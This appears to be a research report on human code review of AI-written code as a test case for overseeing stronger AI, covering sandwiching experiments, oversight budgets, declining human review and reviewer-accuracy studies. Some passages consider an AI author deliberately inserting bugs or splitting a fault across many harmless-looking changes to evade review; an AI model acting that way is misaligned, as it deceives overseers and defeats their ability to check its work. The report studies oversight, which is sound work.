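# Human review of AI-written code as a test case for overseeing stronger AI

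## What is code review, and why compare it with overseeing stronger AI?

Code review is a routine step in software development: before a change becomes part of a program, someone other than its author reads it and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. Until recently, the author and the reviewer were both people. Now coding agents (AI systems that read a codebase, edit it, run commands and submit changes with little human direction) write a large share of new code. Human reviewers often don't have time to closely read the code they approve, and they couldn't fully check some of it even if they tried.

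Since 2016, AI safety researchers have worried about how people can supervise an AI system whose work they cannot fully verify, a problem they call scalable oversight. Code review is an early case of this problem that already happens on a large scale and leaves detailed records.

### One pull request, from proposal to merge

Suppose an online shop decides to accept gift vouchers. A developer, or a coding agent, edits a copy of the shop's code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes with a short description attached. The lines marked with a plus sign are new:

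```diff
 def amount_due(order):
     total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
+    if order.voucher:
+        total = total - order.voucher.value
     return total
```

The author also supplies a test, a small program that checks the new behaviour:

```python
def test_voucher_reduces_amount_due():
    order = Order(items=[Item(price=50)], voucher=Voucher(value=20))
    assert amount_due(order) == 30
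```

A server runs this test together with all the older ones. Fifty minus twenty is thirty, so it passes.

The fault appears when a customer uses a voucher worth 20 to buy a book that costs 15. The amount due is then minus 5. Whether that matters depends on code outside the pull request. Suppose the shop's old payment module treats a negative charge as a refund. The shop then pays the customer 5 in cash, and anyone can turn vouchers into money by buying items that cost less than the voucher. To catch this, a reviewer has to think of a voucher larger than the order and know what the payment module does with negative numbers. Nothing in the changed lines or the passing test points to either.

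A reviewer who sees the problem leaves a comment beside the line. The author changes the calculation so the total never drops below zero, adds a test for the book that costs 15 and uploads a new version. The reviewer approves it, and someone merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the product. The reviewer may also have asked whether the unspent 5 should stay on the voucher. No test could settle that, because it depends on what the shop wants.

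Large companies follow much the same steps. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes the process at Google, where developers review tens of thousands of changes every day. A change's author and reviewers trade comments over successive versions until everyone is satisfied and no automated check blocks the merge. This work takes thousands of developer-years per year.

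The voucher fault is an ordinary kind of bug. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs from the histories of open-source projects and two large industrial codebases. Far more of the industrial bugs than the open-source ones were impossible to infer from the changed lines alone. According to *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026), reviewers get the missing context from a change's description, the bug report behind it, the test results and the surrounding code.

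### What review is for

Formal code review was at first almost entirely a search for errors. In 1976, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a procedure he had developed at IBM. Four people, including a trained moderator and a tester, prepared separately, then met to hear one of them paraphrase the program, covering every branch of its logic. Fagan told teams not to look for solutions in the meeting, since a team works best with one objective at a time. He limited sessions to two hours because people found fewer errors after that.

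For operating-system code he gave rates of about 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, four people need a total of nearly sixty hours to review a thousand lines, not counting the time to correct errors. In one business program of 4,439 statements, inspections found 82 per cent of all the errors known after testing and the first six months of use. That figure excludes errors nobody noticed, as does nearly every estimate of a catch rate, the share of real faults that a reviewer finds.

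Most teams found the meetings too slow and moved to the lighter procedure in the voucher example, where one or a few colleagues read a change on their own screens when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird studied this procedure at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched 17 developers review code, sorted 570 review comments by subject and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. Finding defects was the leading motive for review, ranked first by 44 per cent of the programmers. But only 14 per cent of the comments concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors such as missed corner cases. Comments about making code tidier or more readable were twice as common.

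The count of comments doesn't show that reviewers missed most faults, because nobody knew how many faults the changes contained. The interviews are more informative. Developers said the hard part of reviewing was understanding the change, and they rated finding defects as the purpose that requires the most understanding. Nine in ten said unfamiliar files take them longer to review, and 82 per cent said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper.

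Review also spreads that kind of familiarity. Developers at Microsoft read each other's changes to learn how parts of the system worked and to keep up with colleagues' work, and managers wanted more than one person to understand each part. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) summarises interviews at Google in which developers mainly emphasised education and keeping code readable. In the shop, the reviewer who knows about negative charges may well know because they once reviewed the payment module. If an organisation stops reading its own code, it may catch just as many faults for a while but later have too few people who can spot them.

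Code review is also a way to judge design and hold people accountable. Each approval has the reviewer's name on it, and colleagues remember who let a bad change through. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), which draws on engineers' accounts, likens accountability between human colleagues to a social contract. When an AI system reviewed their code, engineers still felt responsible, but to their own professional standards and no longer to a team.

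### Scalable oversight and how to score an overseer

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of training AI systems well with limited human oversight. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot whose owner could judge the work properly after inspecting it for a few hours, but in practice has time only to glance at the floor. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Some newer work, such as *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. All these uses involve methods meant to let people judge AI output reliably even when the AI knows more or works faster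 than they do.

Such methods are hard to test, because if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, nobody can tell whether the overseer chose well. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, offers a way around this problem. It builds on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching, which places an AI model between specialists who can do a task well and non-specialists who can't do it unaided. The model has much of the relevant knowledge but is unreliable. The non-specialists work with it until they believe they have good answers, without consulting the specialists or their writing. The specialists then mark the results.

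The non-specialists are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that specialists know the right answers. Researchers can therefore count the non-specialists' mistakes, check whether their confidence was justified, change the method and try again. They aim to find a method reliable enough to work the first time when no specialists can check the results.

The 2022 trial was a simplified version. Multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced live specialists, and participants could only chat with the model. One task used exam questions from MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge that participants lacked. The other, QuALITY, used questions about stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

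| Average accuracy | Exam questions (knowledge missing) | Long stories (time missing) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Capable people, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

On both tasks, people working with the model did better than either alone. The model's help closed a little over half of the gap between unaided participants and capable people on the exam questions, where participants lacked knowledge, and somewhat more on the stories, where they lacked time. When the researchers pooled participants' answers, the difference between the tasks grew, with help closing half of the gap on the exam questions and more than four fifths on the stories. The samples were tiny, with four people and 100 questions per task, and the tasks differed in other ways too. Bowman and colleagues also excluded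 one participant from each group who had done too well unaided, and they showed participants the right answer after every question, which no real overseer would get.

Still, the participants' notes suggest why time might be easier to replace. For the stories, they asked the model to quote the passage containing the answer, then looked for the quotation in the text. For the exam questions, they had little to look up and sometimes accepted plausible but false statements. Pooled exam answers with the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, were right only 81 per cent of the time.

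### Too much output, or output beyond understanding

Those two tasks correspond to two shortages that people easily confuse. The first is a shortage of reviewers' time. A competent reviewer could find the voucher fault in perhaps fifteen minutes, but if agents open 300 such pull requests a day, checking them all would take 75 hours a day. More reviewers or faster checks would solve the problem. The second is a shortage of people who can understand the code. For example, an agent might open a pull request that replaces the shop's delivery planner with an algorithm whose correctness rests on mathematics that nobody on the team can follow. Giving the team another month to review it would not help. An outside specialist might be able to check it, but only until agents write code that no person can understand.

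*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, attributes the oversight problem both to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and to AI behaviour that is too complex to evaluate easily. Which matters more is disputed. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) complained that people think mostly about complexity when cost is more central. He argued that an AI system takes so many actions that its overseers have to set a budget of human time for each one, which will be a tiny fraction of what the whole project spends. He also expected much of the danger to come from early powerful models that are not far above human level. He thought it implausible that such a model could take a dangerous action that people would fail to understand even if they spent the project's entire budget on it, but very plausible that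 the action would be too subtle to understand in the few minutes they actually gave it.

On this view, scalable oversight is meant to get better judgement from each hour of human time. Shlegeris granted that the distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, since a check that would require more resources than the whole project is practically impossible. The argument therefore weakens as models become more capable relative to people. Two years later, Bodkin and colleagues took the same position. They expect the volume of output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand, and they know of no research on scaling human oversight to that volume.

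In the comments under the post, one reader asked what it would mean to understand a single action. A reply gave a pull request as an example. An AI system adds a feature, runs some tests and submits the change, and a person has to rate it and decide whether it does harm. Another reply lowered the standard, saying the reviewer only needs to know how good the proposed solution is, not what the best one would be, which is roughly what the shop's reviewer has to do.

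Another commenter agreed with the argument from quantity but raised the problem of obfuscated arguments. The idea comes from research on debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. A system can break the argument for a false claim into so many plausible steps that even an honest expert opponent cannot say which one is wrong. A rough equivalent in code would be a fault spread over 400 pull requests, each harmless when read alone. Extra hours help only if the reviewer knows which changes to read together, so a large enough volume of code makes review harder as well as longer. Later work, including *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), looks for debate rules that block this tactic in tasks too complex for people to verify directly.

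The shortages can also worsen each other in a more ordinary way. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about code verification at OpenAI, Trębacz called errors in AI-written code an obvious risk, but found a subtler one scarier, that "we produce so much code that we stop understanding" what is happening. Her team hired very experienced engineers to judge whether an AI reviewer's comments were correct, and the engineers found this very hard when the code was not their own. Trębacz sometimes dismissed a comment on her own code and needed an hour to find out that it was right. Such difficulty is to be expected, given what developers at Microsoft said about unfamiliar files. A team that skims this year's changes for lack of time will understand the system less well next year, and will no longer be able to judge some changes that it once could have.

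### The comparison as a claim to test

OpenAI's code verification team explicitly compares code review with AI oversight. Trębacz introduced her talk as being about scalable oversight in practice. In a written account with the same title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. They treat review, which in their case is done by an AI reviewer that OpenAI uses daily, as one safety check among several. Inside AI companies, code review and AI oversight partly overlap, because the code under review is used to build the next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people cannot review code as fast as the company's model Claude writes it.

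The comparison rests on a testable claim that what happens to human reviewers as AI-written code multiplies is a fair guide to what will happen to people who supervise stronger AI in general. The two jobs are alike in several ways. The reviewer judges someone else's work in too little time and relies on signs of quality, such as passing tests, that a faulty change can also show. The reviewer also has less to go on when judging the author. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that one can learn a human colleague's strengths and weaknesses, whereas a language model's competence is uneven and varies from one attempt to the next. The author might even be working against the reviewer, a possibility Trębacz and colleagues take seriously when they mention bugs introduced "accidentally or intentionally".

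For code, records of known bugs can also play a role like that of the specialists in the sandwiching design. Faults that reviewers miss tend to surface later, and people fix them and record the fixes. Yang and colleagues used such records to trace 689 bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them, and added 865 that human reviewers had caught before the merge. Anyone can now give those pull requests to a reviewer and count how many of the bugs the reviewer finds. This list of bugs is incomplete, since it includes only those that somebody noticed, and other kinds of work may have no such list.

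Code review least resembles overseeing stronger AI when the AI's output is beyond human understanding, because a skilled person with enough time can still judge most single pull requests. It therefore provides direct evidence about the problem of too much output, but only indirect evidence about output people can't understand. Human review may do poorly even when the only problem is too much output. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agent-written code already gives no real assurance, because people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. It argues that independent AI agents should do the reviewing and call on people only for doubtful or risky changes. If the paper is right, reviewers should approve most agent-written pull requests containing faults that the experimenters know about but the tests miss. If reviewers catch most of the faults when they have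 an hour but few when they have five minutes, Shlegeris's diagnosis fits better.

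## What happens to human review when AI writes most of the code?

The more pull requests are waiting, the less time a reviewer can spend on each, and AI has made code much faster to write than to read. At Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the merged code before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, the share was more than 80 per cent, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief from the Chinese financial news service 金融界, reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing to go public. Nolan (2026), in *engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that top engineers at the two companies had already stopped writing code themselves.

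The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level, though it may count code differently. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. But a larger quantity of code still gives reviewers more to read, and none of these figures measures how much of it a person read. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge.

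### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed account of what happens to review is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI coding tools and when.

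Developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. By this measure, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. The raw increase was larger, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but some of that growth occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers could not tell how much of that shared growth was due to AI. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller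 pieces.

Across the whole company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. By the end, the company labelled roughly 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

| Review a pull request received | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Approximate number, per 100 pull requests before |
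|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 → 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% | 50 → 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 → 100 |
| An automated reviewer examined it (overlaps with the rows above) | 19% | 84% | 19 → 260 |

The last column multiplies the shares by the growth in volume, so it is only a rough guide. Unlike the percentages, it shows that people at this company probably commented on more pull requests than before, perhaps two thirds more, while the number that no person looked at rose about ninefold.

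He and colleagues call an approval without a written comment a silent approval. About half of the company's pull requests already went through this way before coding agents. The record doesn't show whether a silent approval followed twenty minutes of careful reading that turned up nothing or a glance at the title. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled, so most of the extra review load went into silent approvals.

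Waiting times suggest that commented human review had reached its limit. Among merged pull requests that received it, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from first commit to merge at the peak. That threshold was about 63 hours before the surge and still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell. The company merged code faster overall because more changes bypassed commented review, and late in the period it began sending some through AI review and automatic approval.

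Human review declined for all code at once, not just for AI-written code. He et al. compared pull requests from the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 announcement, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. Because review declined for everyone, there was no unaffected group of developers to compare against. The review figures therefore lack the careful comparison behind the productivity estimate, and the records cannot separate the effect of overload from that of a management decision to rely on automation.

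### What steady revert rates can rule out

As human review thinned, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of extra repair work soon after merges. Both should have increased if review had been stopping many serious faults. Developers who submitted AI-written changes did open a bug fix in the same repository within a week more often than those who submitted other changes, by 5.3 percentage points, but they were busier in general and also opened new features more often, by 4.8 points.

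There are several possible reasons, and the data are not enough to tell which are right. The AI-written code may have been about as sound as the code it replaced. Automated reviewers may have caught the problems people stopped looking for, though that depends on how accurate those reviewers are. The lost reviews may not have been catching much, since few of the review comments at Microsoft had concerned defects. Or the measures may be too crude. The company may have applied its AI label to safer changes, and growth in routine pull requests can make reverts a smaller share of the total even when the number of reverts rises. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

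Both measures would probably have missed the gift-voucher fault from the previous section. The follow-up measure counts only fixes by the same author, in the same repository, within 7 or 14 days. Customers might take a month to discover that they could turn vouchers into cash, and the repair might then come from another developer, working on the payment module in a different repository. The fault wouldn't show up as a revert either, because a small correction would fix it without anyone needing to revert the voucher feature.

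Less reassuringly, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. Some of these may fix problems in old code that nobody previously had time for, and others may fix new AI-written code. Without the company's bug reports, He and colleagues could not tell the two apart. They also warn that AI tools write more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to count.

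They conclude that a sudden drop in quality is unlikely, because code that broke things at once would have led to reverts and quick fixes within days. Slower harm would not cause such a quick response. Code can work today but be so hard to understand that next year's changes take twice as long, and a security hole can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. The study has no data on outages, defects or maintenance costs.

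The company was also a favourable place for AI. It paid for the tools without a spending cap, encouraged experiments and had many new repositories. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. He and colleagues therefore treat the productivity gain as an upper bound, and a firm with mostly old code might see a smaller increase in code to review. The case shows that a willing and well-funded company did not expand human review in step with its output, but it doesn't show that no company could. The official target counted merged pull requests, so it rewarded approving a change but not reading it closely.

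Faros AI, which sells analytics about developers' work, compared the periods of lowest and highest AI adoption among 22,000 developers at its customers. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent, and the median time in review rose more than fivefold.

### How public projects treat agents' pull requests

Open-source projects offer far more data. The relationship between author and reviewer is also different, because volunteer maintainers are free to ignore a stranger's coding agent. GitHub, the largest host of such projects, counted more than 17 million agent-written pull requests in June 2026. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22 to 29 per cent of some 120,000 repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

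Maintainers often decline to merge agents' pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in popular repositories and found that 61 per cent were merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents with people in the same five repositories. Maintainers there merged 41 per cent of the agents' pull requests, nearly all of which came from an agent called Devin, and 80 per cent of people's. Pull requests in both groups usually got some response from another account, and about 95 per cent of those approved by someone else were merged in either group. But reviewers approved only 35 per cent of agents' pull requests, compared with 53 per cent of people's. Of the pull requests that weren't approved, 61 per cent of people's were merged anyway, usually by the author, compared with 12 per cent of agents'. In one project, a person's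 pull request to delete some code was merged, while a bot account's pull request for the same deletion stalled.

Much of the high rejection rate for agents' pull requests seems to come from inattention rather than careful scrutiny. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research in which reviewers closed most rejected agent pull requests without commenting on the code, and common reasons for failure included abandonment, duplicated work and failing tests. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45 per cent of pull requests merged when only an AI system had commented, and 68 per cent when only people had. Human comments may help a change get merged, or people may comment mainly on changes they already want. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) cites a comparison in which 54.9 per cent of agents' merged pull requests went in without revision, a share similar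 to that for people. Acceptance rates vary with the agent and the project, and some studies have found higher rates for certain agents than for people.

The share of agent-written changes that merge without any human review depends heavily on when and where it is measured. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted 33,596 pull requests by agents in a collection from 2025. It found that 61 per cent had no review at all, and that AI systems alone had reviewed most of the rest. In the repositories where people's pull requests were available for comparison, however, it counted a person taking part in the review of about 30 per cent of agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of human ones. People's part in these reviews differed somewhat, since about a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it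 to fix a failing test.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked 2,860 public repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from AI agents had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12 per cent, slightly below the 14 per cent for pull requests written by humans. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about twenty minutes to two or three hours. Maintainers seem to have accepted agents' work with little scrutiny at first and then become more cautious.

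But Agarwal and colleagues also looked at who the reviewers were. On average, in 40 per cent of a project's merged agent pull requests, the only human reviewer was the operator, the person who had set the agent to work. Somebody else took part in 25 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for human-written changes. Whether independent review has declined depends on whether the agent is considered an author or a tool. Treating it as the author makes the operator an independent reviewer and raises the 25 per cent to 65. If the agent is a tool, the operator is checking their own work, and independent review is roughly half as common as it is for human-written changes.

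The second way of counting better fits the purpose of review, which is to have a second person who might notice what the first overlooked. An operator may read the agent's code sceptically, but the operator also decided what the agent should do. A developer who asks for a voucher feature without thinking of small orders is unlikely to think of them when reading the result.

Reviewers can put less effort into each review even as the share of changes reviewed rises. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in their first reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over those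 months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, meaning that people check less carefully after many good experiences. But they did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the year, so better code could also explain the rise in approvals and the drop in comments.

More recently, Bodkin and colleagues followed reviews in open-source AI research projects up to June 2026. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that rate barely changed. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Comments per thousand lines dropped to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted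 changes and to 46 per cent on the others. Review became thinner on human-written code too, as it had at the company He and colleagues studied.

Public records also omit a growing amount of code review. Zed, which makes a code editor, has turned off pull requests for one of its projects, where developers review changes while talking to an AI agent. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes that way. Any study that counts pull requests leaves out projects like this, even if their developers read the code carefully.

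### Is review hollowing out, or are people choosing what to read?

Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, and found developers arguing for each answer. One wrote that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests to review is "skimming, not reading". Another said the goal was to "direct attention where it matters" and leave the rest to machines. Enthusiasts and vendors write a disproportionate share of such posts, so the posts are better evidence of what people argue than of how often either happens.

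The kinds of change people skip are part of the evidence that they choose deliberately what to review. Among projects that merged some changes without human review, the unreviewed share of agents' work was 69 per cent for tests, 41 per cent for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25 per cent for bug fixes. For human authors' work, it was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type of change. Maintainers appear to judge which of an agent's changes could do damage and read those. At He and colleagues' company, the number of changes with a human comment also seems to have grown. A falling percentage of reviewed changes may simply mean that the same people are ignoring more trivial code.

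Tests are an odd thing to leave unread, though, because hurried reviewers rely on them. If an agent wrote both the code and the test, the test may pass only because both contain the same mistake. The company's records also show little sign that the sorting worked. If automation had freed reviewers for the difficult changes, one might expect each reviewer to comment in more reviews or finish those reviews sooner. But the median reviewer still commented in about three a month, and the queue for commented review still moved more slowly than before the surge.

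Selective reading is safe only if people can tell in advance which changes need to be read. The voucher pull request had two new lines, a clear purpose and a passing test. A busy reviewer, or a rule that sends only large or sensitive changes to a person, could easily have let it through.

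## How well do people judge code written by AI?

The voucher fault could get past a busy reviewer because nobody read the change closely. An experiment can test whether a close reading would have caught it, which can't be determined from company records. Researchers plant faults in code, give it to reviewers and count how many they find. Most of these experiments predate coding agents, and in them people who had sat down to review the code still missed many of the faults.

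### What reviewers caught before AI

In 2013, researchers hired 30 web developers to search a small web application for security vulnerabilities. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three well-documented types, and no developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of them may have just been more willing to report a possible problem.

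A later experiment used a close relative of the voucher fault. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. In the version that one randomly chosen group received, the price of extra days off worked roughly like this (simplified and put into Python):

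```python
def cost_of_extra_days(days, level):
    return days * price_multiplier(level) * 10
```

The code lets an employee buy minus five days, which makes the cost negative, so the company pays the employee. The other group's version contained an SQL injection vulnerability, which lets an attacker type database code into an input field and have the program run it. Both faults come from failing to check what users enter, and both were fully visible in the changed lines, unlike the voucher fault. But SQL injection is a well-known attack with a recognisable pattern, while reviewers have to think of negative numbers on their own.

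Participants found the SQL injection far more easily. Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Some then found it, but 60 of the 146 never did.

The people who succeeded at the second attempt already had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *Less is More* with 150 participants, whom they told to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect the planted vulnerabilities. A security checklist, even one tailored to the faults in the change, added no significant improvement. Real pull requests rarely come with a hint about what might be wrong, so experiments that tell people to look for security holes probably overstate how often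 reviewers catch them in practice.

Evidence on whether experience helps reviewers is mixed. In the holiday experiment, how often people reviewed code affected whether they found the vulnerability. But in a statistical model of past code reviews, reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a security defect, perhaps because teams give them the harder changes. In the same model, the chance of catching a defect fell as a change touched more files and directories.

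Reviewers can also struggle to tell whether a change preserves a program's behaviour. Case, Ore and Stolee cite earlier research in which students judged this correctly only 44 per cent of the time, but suspect that the tasks were unusually complex. Reviewing refactored code requires the same judgement, and maintainers of public projects often merge agents' refactoring without any human review.

These results don't give a general rate at which people catch faults, because the rate depends heavily on the fault and on what the reviewer expects. Fagan's figure of 82 per cent at IBM is a poor guide to modern practice because it came from formal team inspections. The later experiments tested people working alone, which is closer to how most teams now review.

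### Does it matter if reviewers know that AI wrote the code?

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this point. On sites such as GitHub, a comment on a pull request can include a proposed revision of a few lines, which others can accept with one click. Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a change that included such a revision and accept or reject it. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited the revision to a person or an AI system, and they controlled for whether the revision was correct.

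Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions or on how much complexity affected them. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but it gives little reason to expect that a notice saying "written by AI" will make people catch more mistakes.

The experiment separates what people believe about a revision's origin from the code itself. Real AI-written code may differ from human code in ways that a label can't reproduce. Agarwal and colleagues cite research finding that it is more verbose, although studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger overall. If agents do write more complicated code than people do, reviewers will accept more mistakes from them even if they trust AI no more than they trust people.

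*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two smaller experiments with students that found some effects of labels. In one, by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written, which at that time meant written by an automated repair tool. In the other, by Tang and colleagues, 28 students checked and repaired AI-written code, and telling them that AI had written it increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance.

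*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to study how labelling code as AI-written changes the way people read it. The researchers gave 32 practitioners from 20 organisations four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed. In two of the four files, labels credited some passages to a fictional AI tool and quoted the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same passages without labels, so the researchers could attribute differences in reading to the label.

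Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, for one 25-line passage. It made little difference for very short passages. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between pauses, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label did not change this distance. Many participants said they had read the AI code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had read it in the same way and taken longer.

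The extra seconds may still have helped. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. They also planted faults in their own files but did not count how many each person found, so their experiment does not show whether the label improved anyone's judgement. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 participants said they had used. That comparison can show that the AI followed the instruction, but not that the instruction was sensible. For example, a reviewer could spend another 15 seconds confirming that the formula for holiday prices matches the request without considering negative numbers.

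Twelve of the 32 participants also said they applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager thought people made more logical errors than AI did, and paid little attention to the labelled code unless there was time left over. If the label makes some reviewers stricter and others more relaxed, the two reactions might partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of people, which could be one reason Singh and colleagues found no overall effect.

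Reviewers may not know what influences them. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six fixes for real bugs in a Java charting program. Labels described each fix as high or low priority and its author as a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a junior one paid $40. The priority label changed how long students spent on a fix, and they rated the quality of high-priority fixes higher, although the researchers had controlled for quality. The seniority label changed where they looked. Neither label changed which fixes they accepted, and the students reported that neither had influenced them.

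### What reviewers say they require, and what they do

This makes it risky to take reviewers' accounts at face value, but the accounts do show what standards reviewers think they should apply. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about human and AI authors. At first, 64.9 per cent trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, 24.3 per cent trusted both equally and 10.9 per cent trusted AI-written ones more.

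| What respondents said about their own reviewing | Human-written pull requests | AI-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Their initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| They approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If a doubt remains that they can't resolve in time, they block approval | 19.4% | 43.9% |
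| If such a doubt remains, they approve and record it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| They check difficult logic by running through it in their heads | 56.4% | 46.2% |

The last row seems inconsistent with the third. Respondents were more likely to insist on their own reasoning before approving AI-written code, yet fewer said they worked through its logic in their heads. Some had apparently switched to other methods. For AI-written code, 65.0 per cent said they run or inspect tests, compared with 52.1 per cent for human-written code, and 20.5 per cent said they rewrite part of the logic themselves, compared with 11.1 per cent. But respondents did not report using more methods in total, so the stricter standard may not mean more checking.

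The survey put the two kinds of pull request side by side, with the human version first, which may have encouraged people to exaggerate the contrast. Rahman and colleagues present the answers as stated judgements and do not claim to have observed anyone reviewing.

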